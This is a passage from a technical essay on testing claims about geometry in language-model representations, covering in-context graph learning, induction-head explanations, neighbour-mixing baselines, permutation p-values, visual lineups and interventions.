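where hᵢ is the class mean of word i, and A(i,j) is 1 if words i and j are linked and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when linked words have similar vectors. It would also be zero if all the vectors were identical, so they repeated the measurement after standardising the vectors and got similar but noisier results. As the text grew longer, the energy fell, and it reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. They took this to mean that the model first learns the structure of the grid and then uses it to predict.

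They considered whether the model might just be copying what it had seen. If it predicted perfectly from any word it had seen once before, its accuracy after l words would be 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l for a graph of n words. Neither this curve nor a version that required two sightings matched the model's accuracy, which rose slowly at first and then faster. This rules out copying that is perfect after one or two sightings, but not copying that becomes more reliable with repetition, which could produce a different curve.

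They also took the vector of the last word in the text and replaced its coordinates on the first two components with those of another word. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time on the grid and 61% on the ring, compared with 17% and 20% without the change. Replacing three coordinates instead of two raised the figures to 68% and 77%. Park and colleagues concluded that the components have some causal role but do not fully explain the predictions.

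### The familiar week and a new one

Some words already form a ring before the model reads any prompt. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped sparse-autoencoder features that point in similar directions and plotted the part of the representation that each group reconstructs. In some groups from GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week or the months of the year lay in order around a circle. The circle was usually clearest on PC2 and PC3, because PC1 showed how strongly the group was active.

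Seven fully random points also surround their centre, so a ring of seven dots is not evidence of structure. The order of the labels is better evidence. Seven labels can go round a circle in 360 orders if the direction doesn't matter, so a random plot puts the days of the week in order one time in 360. That could easily happen by luck among a few hundred plots. For the twelve months, the chance is about one in 20 million.

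The circles are therefore learned, but learning them may take very little. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces them to how often months appear near each other in text, using the same table of normalised co-occurrence as Nava and Wyart. If each entry depends only on how many months apart the two months are, each row is the row above shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a table are waves that fit a whole number of times into the year. Each wave comes in two equally strong versions, a cosine and a sine, and plotting one against the other gives a circle. For historical years, which don't wrap round, the same approach predicts Lissajous curves like those of a random walk.

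In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) tested this on the names of the months in 17 million words of Wikipedia. The average co-occurrence at each gap explained 87% of the variation in co-occurrence between pairs of months. After they aligned each plane, the predicted positions on the first four components matched the real ones with an average cosine of 0.96. Alignment alone can produce some agreement, and the average was 0.35 when they shuffled the month labels.

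Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months and still recovered the circle from vectors of 1,000 numbers. Other words carry the same information, since "ski" appears more often with "December" and "beach" with "August".

To compare this learned circle with a new one, Park and colleagues linked the seven days in a different ring, joining days that are not consecutive in the week, and gave the model pairs of linked days. At layer 21, the learned circle stayed on PC1 and PC2, and the new ring appared on PC3 and PC4. The energy decreased only on PC3 and PC4. With enough text, the model's predictions followed the new ring, even though it was not the most prominent pattern in the plot.

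### Heads that copy the previous word

Andy Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argues that the model solves the task by copying and that the grid is a by-product. An induction circuit combines two kinds of attention head. A previous-token head adds information about the preceding token to each token's vector. An induction head then attends to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the text, the circuit predicts "bird" when "apple" appears again. On a random walk, every word that ever followed "apple" is a neighbour of "apple", so the copied prediction is always valid.

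The previous-token heads could also produce the grid. In a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour of the current one, so these heads mix each word's vector with that of a neighbour. Over many occurrences, each neighbour comes first about equally often, and the class mean becomes roughly the word's own vector plus the average of its neighbours' vectors. Arditi tested this with 16 random vectors of 4,096 numbers. PCA showed a shapeless cloud. He then replaced each vector eᵢ with

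eᵢ + average of eⱼ over the neighbours j of i

and PCA showed a clear 4 × 4 grid.

To test the idea in Llama-3.1-8B, he ranked its 1,024 attention heads by how closely they followed each of the two patterns on repeated sequences of random tokens. He then switched off the top-ranked heads and ran the grid task again.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Grid in the PCA plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | clear |
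| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 | not shown |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | still there |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 | not shown |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | gone |
| 32 random other heads | about 0.85 | not shown |

Removing the previous-token heads stopped accuracy from improving as the text grew longer, but removing the induction heads did not. The larger effect of removing previous-token heads makes sense because they are the first stage of the circuit.

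Individual occurrences of words also fit the explanation. Arditi projected the last 200 tokens of a text onto the plane of the class means. Occurrences of "math" that followed "plane" tended to lie between the average positions of "math" and "plane", and those that followed "egg" lay nearer to "egg".

### Why one mixing step is enough

In the formula X = ME, the mixing matrix is now M = I + P, where row i of P divides a total weight of 1 equally among the neighbours of item i. On a ring, each item becomes its own random vector plus half of each neighbour's. The inner products of the mixed vectors follow from counting what they share:

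| Steps apart on the ring | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product | 1.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Squared distance | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 3 |

Two neighbours each contain all of their own vector and half of the other's, which gives ½ + ½ = 1. Items two steps apart each contain half of the middle item's vector, which gives ½ × ½ = 0.25. Items three or more steps apart have no vectors in common and are all equally far apart, so the mixed vectors contain no direct information about which items lie on opposite sides of the ring.

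PCA recovers the whole ring from these local similarities because the eigenvectors are again waves. Take a wave that fits k times round a ring of n items. At every item, the average of its values at the two neighbours is cos(2πk/n) times its value at the item itself. Multiplying by M therefore scales the wave by 1 + cos(2πk/n), and multiplying by MMᵀ scales it by the square:

λₖ = (1 + cos(2πk/n))²

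Mixing strengthens slow waves and almost cancels fast ones, in which neighbours have opposite signs. Centring removes the constant wave, k = 0. For a ring of 10 items, the others are:

| Waves round the ring (k) | Eigenvalue | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.27, twice | 59.5% |
| 2 | 1.71, twice | 31.2% |
| 3 | 0.48, twice | 8.7% |
| 4 | 0.04, twice | 0.7% |
| 5 | 0, once | 0% |

The first two components are the cosine and sine of the slowest wave, so the plot shows the items in order around a circle. They account for 59.5% of the variance, compared with 22% for ten fully random vectors.

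Park and colleagues' ring prompts differ slightly from this model because they contain random pairs of neighbours instead of a walk. Only the second word of each pair follows a neighbour. The first follows a random word, whose average contribution is the same for every item, so centring removes it. This halves the mixing and lowers the share of the first two components to 44%, which is still twice the random level.

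For the 4 × 4 grid, one mixing step puts 37% of the variance on the first two components, compared with 13% for 16 fully random vectors. The plotted grid is also distorted, with the links between the four central words more than twice as long as those at the corners. Park and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Llama, with wider spacing in the middle than at the edges, and attributed this to the walk visiting central words more often. But neighbour mixing produces this distortion even when every word counts equally.

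The other measurements do not separate Llama from mixed random vectors either. On the ring of 10, mixing reduces the average squared distance between linked items to 41% of the average over all pairs, so Dirichlet energy should fall. Park and colleagues also proved that if class means minimise this energy without collapsing, their leading components match the graph's spectral embedding. This embedding is a standard way of drawing a graph so that values change as little as possible across its links. For Llama's grid, they measured a cosine of about 0.95 between each component and its prediction. One mixing step on random vectors gives 0.99, once the tied components are aligned.

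Neighbour mixing can also account for the result with the days of the week. Suppose the new ring joins days two apart, so that it runs Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday and so on. Mixing along this ring multiplies the variance of the familiar weekday circle by 0.60 and the variance of the new ring's circle by 2.64. If the familiar circle starts with more than 4.4 times the variance of the new one, it stays on PC1 and PC2, and the new one appears on the next two components. The order of the components then depends on how strong the familiar circle was before mixing, and explaining it doesn't require competition between two meanings of the days.

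### What the mixing model leaves out

Arditi notes that a real attention head transforms the previous token's vector before adding it. The head's weights keep only some directions and can turn them into others. If the copied vector came out unrelated to the original, two neighbours on a ring would share nothing, while items two steps apart would still share a copy of the item between them. For a ring of 10, PC1 would then separate every other item from the rest, and the circle would explain only as much variance as a rapidly alternating pattern. A grid would split like the black and white squares of a chessboard. The explanation therefore requires copies that still resemble the original word. The occurrences of "math" that lie between "math" and the preceding word suggest that they do.

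It is harder to explain why the grid becomes clear only after many tokens, since previous-token heads work from the start of the text. Better averaging cannot be the whole reason, because a 50-token window holds about as many occurrences of each word late in the text as early on.

Arditi points to a possible answer in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025). The paper analyses a simplified transformer in which each word attends to earlier occurrences of its neighbours anywhere in the text. As the text grows, these occurrences become a more reliable sample, and each word's vector stabilises. Every layer then averages over neighbours again, which increasingly favours slow waves. On the ring of 10, a second mixing step raises the share of the first two components from 59.5% to 77%.

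Yang, Tanaka and Hu assume this attention pattern instead of deriving it, though they report that it accounts for more than 70% of the attention connections in real models. The pattern also resembles the behaviour of induction heads, but Arditi found that the grid remained without the 32 strongest induction heads. Weaker heads might do the averaging, but neither study tested this.

### Does the model use the grid?

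Switching off the induction heads lowered accuracy to 0.40 but left the grid intact, so the grid alone is not enough to solve the task. The model may still use the grid. If it did not, removing the grid should leave accuracy unchanged, but accuracy also fell when Arditi removed it.

Jack Ransome's *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (2026) removed the grid more directly. He combined the leading components from ten runs into a three-dimensional space and deleted it from the model's vectors. Accuracy fell from 89% to 70%, while deleting three random dimensions had no effect. Deleting the space also lowered accuracy after he had switched off previous-token heads. With 32 of them off, accuracy fell from 28% to 20%, close to the 19% expected from guessing. Ransome concludes that the geometry is part of how these heads help the model, though not all of it.

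Like the random subspace that Gurnee and colleagues deleted, three random dimensions are an easy baseline to beat. Neighbour mixing could also explain the result, because it makes the plane of the plot out of the words' own vectors, weighted by their positions on the grid. Deleting that plane makes the words harder to tell apart, which could impair an induction head because it has to match the current word to its earlier occurrences. The same objection applies to moving words on the map. Giving "apple" the coordinates of "sand" makes its vector more like that of "sand", and a copying circuit might then look up what followed "sand". To rule this out, researchers could delete an equally large part of the differences between words that is unrelated to the grid.

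Ransome's own results support this account of the plane. Separate runs used nearly the same plane when he kept both the words and their places, but barely related planes when he kept the words and moved them to new places. A plane made of weighted word vectors has to change when the words move, while a general-purpose map inside the model would not need to.

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, asked whether models can use the grid for anything else. They call a representation inert in a given context if it is present but has no causal effect on the model's response. They tested three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13b on grids and on straight lines of words. The models reliably continued the walk when it was part of their own unfinished reply. The models often failed when the walk was in the user's message and they had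 to begin a new reply with the next word, even though the geometry was about equally good in both cases.

In a second task, the prompt gave the walk and then examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the word two places below it on the grid. The models reached about 40% on the 4 × 4 grid and did worse in most other settings. Some models scored over 75% when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle.

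We would expect these failures from copying and neighbour mixing. When a new reply begins, the last token is no longer a word from the walk, so an induction head has nothing useful to match. In the examples of the rule, the tokens before each word are no longer its neighbours on the grid, and Lepori and colleagues found that linked words were less similar there than in the walk. However, arbitrary rules are a demanding test, and a model could be able to use the grid to continue the walk but not for anything else.

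They also tested reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which write out long chains of thought before answering. These models did better on lines of words, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. When the prompt included the coordinates, Gemini 2.5 Pro made almost no mistakes. The researchers could not examine these models' internal vectors, so the results provide little evidence about geometry. Newer models may do better.

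### Two graphs in one prompt

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that copying is only part of the explanation. They gave Llama-3.1-8B text that switched between walks on a 4 × 4 grid and a ring. In one version, both graphs used the same 16 words. They report that when the text contained equal amounts of both kinds of walk, PCA recovered both graphs in perpendicular subspaces. They argue that a circuit that only counts local transitions would blend the two graphs together.

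But neighbour mixing can also keep two graphs apart. For example, 16 items with random vectors can form one ring, while a second ring joins each item to those three places away. If half of each item's neighbours come from each ring, the mixing matrix is M = I + ½P₁ + ½P₂. PC1 and PC2 then show the first ring, with 34% of the variance, and PC3 and PC4 show the second, with 20%. The two planes are exactly perpendicular, although the mixing is entirely local. A grid and a ring would usually separate less cleanly, depending on where the words are placed. Kowalyshyn and colleagues did not run a neighbour-mixing baseline with their own arrangement, which would have shown how cleanly its grid and ring separate. Their figure draws the same plot twice, once with the grid's links and once with the ring's, and they leave measuring the angles between the subspaces to future work.

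They measure fit to the ring by dividing the Dirichlet energy by the overall spread of the class means, and lower values mean a better fit. This value rose from 0.785 to 0.828 as the text grew to 1,400 tokens and the ring became visible in the plot. By their own measure, the fit therefore became slightly worse, although they describe the geometry and the model's accuracy as moving together. The rise is smaller than the uncertainty of 0.076 they give for the later value, so there may have been no change. For a ring of 16 words, fully random vectors would score 1.07, and one full mixing step would lower this to 0.40. Llama's vectors thus fit the ring better than chance at both lengths, but much less well than mixed random vectors do. The plot could still have become clearer, since it shows only two dimensions and the energy counts them all.

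Kowalyshyn and colleagues also intervened on the model by copying the final token's vector from a grid text into a ring text that ended in the same word. They measured how far the model's preference moved from the word's ring neighbours to its grid neighbours. It moved 60% of the way when they copied the vector after layer 16, 86% after layer 26, and 99% after layer 30. By layer 30, however, the vector already contains nearly everything that determines the next word, so copying it would transfer the prediction regardless of how the model had computed it.

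They tried to rule out copying by separately testing grid links that never appeared in the ring text. The transplanted vector also raised the probability of the neighbours joined by these links. But the vector came from the grid text, where a walk of 1,400 steps crosses each of the 24 links about 58 times. An induction circuit could have retrieved the neighbours from that text before the transplant. A better test would use links missing from both texts.

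Their last experiment is harder to explain by copying. They computed the average difference between the final vectors of grid texts and ring texts, then added five times this difference to the final vector of new ring texts. This moved the model's preference 45% of the way towards the grid. Random vectors of the same length moved it 2%, and differences computed from shuffled labels moved it slightly the other way. Adding a single direction can therefore make the model favour one graph over the other, but that direction may not represent the graph's shape. A walk on the grid visits each central word twice as often as each corner word, while a walk on the ring visits all words equally. If the words kept their places from text to text, the added vector might only make central words more likely, which would favour the grid because those words have the most neighbours there. Using two graphs in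 which every word has the same number of neighbours would remove this difference in frequency.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying operates alongside a representation of the whole graph. Their steering results are compatible with this conclusion, but copying alone could also explain both the two-graph plot and the results from the transplanted vectors.

### The weekday circle and base-10 addition

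Engels and colleagues tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circle of weekdays to answer prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". At the token for the starting day, they replaced the vector's position on the circle with that of another day and set the rest of the vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire vector. When they tried positions off the circle in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the angle. They concluded that the models use the circle to calculate. GPT-2 also has such circles but solved only 8 of 49 weekday problems, so having the circle is not enough to solve them.

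*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers calendar questions by ordinary addition rather than by turning round the circle. Asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. The addition takes place around layer 18, where the same 28 neurons also help with weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the vector from the month question into an ordinary addition problem, the model answered with the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never with a month.

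At the final token, where this addition takes place, the answer did not form a circle until layers 22 to 25, after the model had already computed it. This fits the findings of Engels and colleagues, because they changed the circle at the token for the starting day, which changes the day the model starts from. The model can get the day from the circle and still do the sum in ordinary numbers.

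## How to choose a baseline and test a pattern

Whether a pattern counts as evidence depends on the baseline. A ring of ten words is unusual compared with ten random vectors, but not if those vectors have been mixed with their neighbours. The table lists six common baselines.

| Baseline | What it preserves | What it destroys | A claim it can refute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully random vectors | The number of items and dimensions | All relations between items, and uneven variance | "Two components explain 33% of the variance of seven items, so the items lie close to a plane" |
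| Covariance-matched noise | The average, the principal directions and the variance along each | Clusters, curves and relations between particular items | "PC1 dominates, so the points form two groups" |
| Random vectors with the suspected relation built in | That relation, such as shared steps or mixing with neighbours | Meaning, and every other relation | "The points form a grid, so the model has built a map" |
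| Shuffled labels | Every vector and every dot in the plot | Which label belongs to which dot | "The labels follow the shape" |
| Shuffled input text | The trained model, the words and their frequencies | Word order and whatever depends on it | "The shape reflects grammar" |
| Untrained network | The architecture and the input | Everything the model learned | "Training produced this pattern" |

Shuffling the labels changes only which label each point gets, while shuffling the text requires running the model again. Scrambled text is rare in training data, so if a pattern disappears after the text is shuffled, the unusual input may be the reason.

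A baseline should include every simpler cause of the pattern and leave out only the structure the analyst claims to have found. If a simpler cause is missing, the real data can show a stronger pattern than the baseline because of that cause. A baseline that already contains the claimed structure cannot provide evidence for the claim, even when the claim is true. For example, the random-branch embedding contains the parse tree, so it cannot test whether BERT's vectors contain that tree, but a random walk in sentence order can.

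Analysts can't be sure they have listed every simpler cause of a pattern. For example, few would have thought to include counts of nearby words in a baseline for Gemma's word categories before Nava and Wyart showed that those counts are enough to produce a hierarchy.

### Surrogate data for brain recordings

Neuroscientists have a well-developed answer to a similar problem. In analyses using jPCA, the variant of PCA that looks for rotations, the joint activity of neurons in an animal's motor cortex seems to rotate when the animal reaches for a target. This might happen simply because each neuron's activity changes smoothly over time, the activity of many neurons rises and falls together, and similar reaches evoke similar activity.

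Ordinary shuffles cannot preserve all of these properties at once. *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* notes that shuffling time points preserves the correlations between neurons but not the smoothness, while shuffling task conditions does the reverse.

Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham solved this in 2017 by generating artificial recordings, called surrogate data. They treated a recording as a box of numbers with three axes: neurons, time points and conditions (such as the direction of a reach). They computed one covariance matrix for each axis and then drew new recordings from the most random distribution that matches all three on average. This is a normal distribution whose inverse covariance matrix is a sum of three terms:

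Σ⁻¹ = K(neurons) + K(times) + K(conditions)

Each term links only entries that differ along its own axis. For example, K(times) links one neuron's activity in one condition at different times. As a result, the covariance between neuron A now and neuron B later equals the covariance between B now and A later, so no neuron consistently leads another. A rotation requires such a lead, as when a sine wave follows a cosine by a quarter of a cycle. The surrogates therefore contain the simpler causes but no systematic rotation, although some draws will rotate a little by chance.

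*Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* describes a later use of the method, in which researchers drew 1,000 surrogates and ran jPCA on each. The rotations were significantly stronger in the real neurons than in the surrogates.

The same method could test claims about paths through a language model, with axes for texts, layers and coordinates. It would not work for a plot of class means, because the surrogates preserve the covariance between items. That covariance is the items' Gram matrix, which determines the whole plot, so if the class means form a ring, every surrogate would show the same ring.

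### The test, step by step

1. Write down the claim and the simpler causes that might explain the pattern, and choose a baseline that contains them.
2. Fix the layer, the texts, the token position and the measurement before seeing the results. An analyst who needs to explore first can do so on half of the texts and run the test on the other half.
3. Compute the measurement in the full space as well as in the plot.
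4. Generate N draws of the baseline and run the same pipeline on each. This includes averaging, rescaling, any trained projection and any search over layers or components.
5. Count the draws that do at least as well as the real data. If there are b of them, report p = (1 + b)/(1 + N).
6. Report how far the real data are from the baseline's average, and how much the baseline varies.

Parallel analysis applies this kind of test to a component's variance. Skipping part of step 4 can invalidate the result. Suppose an analyst picks the most striking of 15 pairs of components in the real data but always uses PC1 and PC2 in the baseline. If each pair independently has a 5% chance of looking significant, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. Training a probe only on the real vectors gives them a similar advantage, so the analyst should train a new probe on each baseline draw. A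 random projection is also worth trying. For word senses in BERT, it did almost as well as a trained one.

Step 5 uses (b + 1)/(N + 1) instead of b/N, the fraction of baseline draws that score at least as well as the real data. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains why b/N is wrong. If the real data are just one more draw from the baseline, their score is equally likely to take any rank among the N + 1 scores. Each value of b from 0 to N then has probability 1/(N + 1), so the probability of getting b or fewer is (b + 1)/(N + 1). With 19 draws, for example, the real data have a one in 20 chance of coming first. When they do, the formula gives p = 0.05, while b/N gives 0.

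The difference is small for a single test but matters across many. Phipson and Smyth imagine testing 30,000 genes, none of which has any effect, with 1,000 shuffles each. About 30 genes would get b/N = 0 and would still count as significant after any correction for multiple tests.

Testing 480 PCA plots, a number easily produced from Llama-3.1-8B, raises the same problem. With 99 draws per plot, about five plots would get b/N = 0 by chance. The correct formula never goes below 0.01 with 99 draws, so no plot could meet the strict Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/480. Meeting it would take at least 9,599 draws per plot. Treating the search as part of the pipeline needs less computation. After putting scores from different layers on a common scale, the analyst records the best score among all 480 plots for each draw and compares the real data's best score with those.

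Shuffling labels can't produce a very small p-value when there are few items. About one shuffle in 360 puts the days of the week in perfect order around a circle, so the p-value settles near 0.003 even for a perfect circle, however many shuffles the analyst runs.

### A ring of ten words

Suppose the first two components account for 60.0% of the variance among ten words from a ring prompt, and the analyst compares this share with 999 draws of fully random vectors in 4,096 dimensions. The share in the random draws is about 24% and varies by only a fraction of a percentage point. None of the draws reaches 60%, so b = 0 and p = 1/1,000.

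With neighbour mixing, the average is 59.5% and the standard deviation is about 0.5 percentage points, so roughly 170 of the 999 draws should reach 60%, giving p ≈ 0.17. The ring clearly differs from a shapeless cloud, but it is no stronger than neighbour mixing would produce.

Because the standard deviation is small, a slightly wrong mixing weight can also produce a low p-value. If the model added the average of a word's neighbours with a weight of 1.1 instead of 1, mixing alone would raise the share to 61.4%, almost four standard deviations above the baseline's average, and p would probably be 0.001. A low p-value shows only that this exact baseline is wrong, so the analyst should try a range of weights or estimate the weight from other data. A single mixing step can't raise the share above about 66% at any weight, so a share of 75% would need another explanation, such as a second mixing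 step.

Distances between words distinguish mixing from a true circle better than explained variance does, because both mixing and a true circle concentrate the variance on two components. After one mixing step, all words three or more places apart are equally far from one another. On a perfect circle of ten words, the squared distance between opposite words is 1.53 times that between words three places apart. An analyst who chose this ratio in step 2 and computed it in the full space would learn more from the same data.

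### Picking the real plot out of a lineup

A single number may not measure the feature a viewer notices, and choosing the number after seeing the plot defeats the purpose of the test. Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics*, give the example of an analyst who notices two clusters and then "confirms" them with a test for two groups on the same data. This test does not account for all the other shapes the analyst would have found equally striking.

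In a lineup, named after the police procedure, the analyst hides the real plot among plots of baseline data and asks someone who has not seen it to pick the one that differs. The software described in R Documentation's *The line-up protocol* shows 20 plots by default. If the real data are another draw from the baseline, the viewer has a one in 20 chance of picking them, whatever features the viewer responds to, so the analyst doesn't have to list those features beforehand.

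More viewers make the test more sensitive. If five people guess independently among 20 plots, the chance that at least three pick the real one is about 0.001. Each person should get a new set of baseline plots, since one unusual baseline plot could otherwise mislead them all.

Buja and colleagues also propose a warm-up, which they name after the Rorschach inkblot test, in which analysts look at plots of baseline data to learn how much structure chance can produce. Comparing real and artificial pictures is older than computer graphics. They describe a 1954 study in which astronomers tested a model of how galaxies cluster by constructing an artificial photographic plate with about 2,700 fictitious galaxies. Human "computers" worked from printed tables of random numbers and drew the plot by hand.

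Lineups can also test plots that use a trained projection. Roy Chowdhury, Cook and colleagues (2015), in *Using visual statistical inference to better understand random class separations*, applied them to a published study of gene activity that had mistakenly found real separation between groups. According to slides from CUSO (2015), a university network in western Switzerland, the data had 40 randomly selected measurements for each of 48 wasps in four groups, such as queens and workers. The plot showed the two-dimensional projection that best separated the groups. With 40 measurements, a flat boundary can split 48 random points into almost any two groups, so we should expect clear separation even from noise. A fair lineup therefore makes each of the 19 comparison plots by shuffling the group labels and finding the best projection again.

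When plotting a language model's representations, the analyst must also use the same kinds of lines and colours in every panel. If only the real plot had lines joining related words, any viewer could find it. How strict a lineup is depends on its baseline. Almost anyone could spot a ring of ten words among 19 shapeless clouds, but few could spot it among 19 rings made by neighbour mixing.

### Checking on new data

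Held-out data guard against patterns that arise by chance or through searching. For class means, an analyst can average half of each word's occurrences, compute the plane of the plot from those averages, and project the averages of the other half onto that plane. If the words differ only through sampling noise, the second set of averages will not reproduce the arrangement of the first.

The right held-out data depends on the claim. Tokens from one text share a topic and vocabulary, so testing a claim about texts in general requires whole new texts. Testing a claim about a category requires new words from that category. For example, Park and colleagues projected held-out words for mammals onto the direction for mammals.

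Finding a pattern again in new data does not rule out a simple cause, because the same cause usually operates there too. A second random walk shows the same arc as the first, and new occurrences of the ten ring words are again mixed with their neighbours. Testing a pattern therefore takes both replication, to check that it recurs, and a good baseline, to check whether a simple cause could produce it.

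### What untrained networks can match

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging study. Researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had run thousands of tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. The 2025 paper reports a similar result for BERT, a language model, with random weights. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged each sentence's vectors, and ran PCA at every layer. Some components correlated (p < 0.05) with whether the review was positive.

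The researchers point out that a correction for multiple tests should remove those correlations. In other experiments, which are harder to dismiss, they trained probes on a normal BERT and on 100 copies with new random weights, then computed p-values with the formula above. On 1,000 film-review sentences, the normal BERT predicted sentiment far better than guessing at every layer. The test could not distinguish it from the random copies at any layer, although the normal BERT's advantage over them grew in the later layers. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, the normal BERT beat the random copies only in the middle layers.

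The formula X = ME explains much of this. An untrained network gives each word a random starting vector. Ignoring word positions, a sentence's average vector is a sum of these random vectors, weighted by how often each word occurs, which is what the sentence's row of M lists. Sentences that share words therefore have similar vectors, so a probe can learn that "awful" suggests a negative review even though the network is untrained.

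The third experiment kept the trained starting vectors of Pythia-160m, a small open model, and randomised only the layers above them. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The starting vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, which fell to 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did better than the random ones, clearly so by the end of the network. So training had put much of the geographic information into the starting vectors, and the later layers added a smaller amount.

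Sparse autoencoders raise the same concern. Researchers often judge the autoencoders' features with an automated score. One language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes an explanation of the feature. A model then uses the explanation to predict whether highlighted words activate the feature. A score of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect prediction.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, computed this score for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

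- the trained model;
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings kept;
- the model as it was before training began;
- the trained model with a new random vector at every occurrence of a token, so that a word has no fixed identity.

In the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped across the layers, while the version without fixed word identities scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and randomised versions was larger in the smallest models. This agrees with earlier work cited by Heap and colleagues, where such scores clearly separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones.

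Their fifth version suggests that the high scores come from features that respond to one particular word. Random layers still receive the same vector each time a word occurs, so these features survive and are easy to explain. Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained model, but it was generally lower and did not grow in the random models, so the random models' features mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

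They also show why random layers preserve structure. In the notation used here, passing the points X = ME through a layer that multiplies by a matrix W gives

XW = M(EW)

The mixing matrix M stays the same, and only the vectors it combines change. If W is large and random, it also roughly preserves inner products, so the PCA plot stays nearly the same. Real layers are not linear, but Heap and colleagues found in simulations that small random networks preserved this kind of structure and sometimes sharpened it.

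Heap and colleagues show that a high average score is not enough to establish that a feature reflects something the model learned to compute. They do not conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

### Where baselines mislead

An untrained network is sometimes a poor baseline because it contains real information. Any network that keeps different words apart represents the fact that they differ. Heap and colleagues accept that when an autoencoder finds features for single words in a random network, it may be describing that network correctly. If the trained and untrained networks score the same, the result therefore refutes the claim that training produced the pattern, but not the claim that the information is present. Analysts can narrow the question by choosing which parts to randomise, as in the experiment with place names, or by using a partly trained version of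 the model.

An untrained network can also be too weak a baseline. The untrained GPT-2 produces nearly straight paths, so any curve in the trained model's paths looks like a result of training.

Some baselines, such as random rotations of a representation, cannot test a PCA plot. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests rotations as one of several comparisons that take little compute. A rotation preserves every distance, so PCA returns the same plot each time. All N draws match the real data exactly, and p = 1 for any pattern, real or not. Rotations are useful for testing other claims, such as the claim that individual coordinates have a meaning.

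A strict baseline can also hide a real effect, especially in a small sample. The researchers who found significant rotations in the motor cortex repeated the test with fewer neurons from the same recordings, to match the smaller number of muscles they had recorded. The rotations were no longer significant, so anyone who had recorded only that many neurons might have concluded that there was no rotation.

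A pattern can fail to beat a baseline even when the claimed structure is present. An analyst can find out how much a failure means by adding the claimed structure to baseline data at a realistic strength and repeating the test many times. A failure on the real data is informative if the test detects the added structure in 95% of these trials, but much less so if it detects it in only 20%. Even a sensitive test cannot distinguish between two explanations that predict the same measurement. For example, a model might use a ring of words as a map while its vectors look exactly like the result of neighbour mixing.

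Not every plot needs these tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. It also argues that the tests usually take modest effort, since many baselines reuse stored vectors or need only one more run of the model, and 20 draws can give a p-value below 0.05.

### What interventions add

The tests described so far concern how the points are arranged. To learn whether a model uses that arrangement, researchers change the representation and check whether the output changes. They can delete a direction, add a vector, or replace part of one representation with the same part of another.

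A useful control makes a change as large as the one being tested but leaves the claimed structure intact. Deleting a few random directions usually changes too little to serve as a control. Researchers should also measure outputs that ought to stay the same, as Gurnee and colleagues did for tokens other than line breaks.

Large networks often have backup routes, so deleting one part can fail to reveal that the network uses it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network copies an input of 0 or 1 to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Setting either unit to 0 leaves the output unchanged, because the other still passes on the input. A researcher who deleted only one unit at a time would conclude that the network needs neither. But setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, so swapping in a value from another input reveals an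 influence that deletion misses.

Swapping can also make a model appear to use a direction that it normally doesn't use. Suppose a representation has two coordinates. The first is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but later layers ignore it. The second determines the output and is 0 for every statement. A researcher copies the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) from a true statement at (1, 0) to a false one at (−1, 0), replacing the false statement's own component. The result is (0, 1). The output changes from 0 to 1, so the researcher may conclude that the model uses information about truth from this direction, although it never does so in normal use.

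Comparing the altered vector with real ones would reveal the error, because no real statement has a second coordinate of 1. Using PCA would also have avoided the error here, because PC1 of these data is the first coordinate alone, and swapping that coordinate doesn't change the output. Methods that search for the direction that changes the output most are more prone to this error than methods that take directions from a PCA plot.

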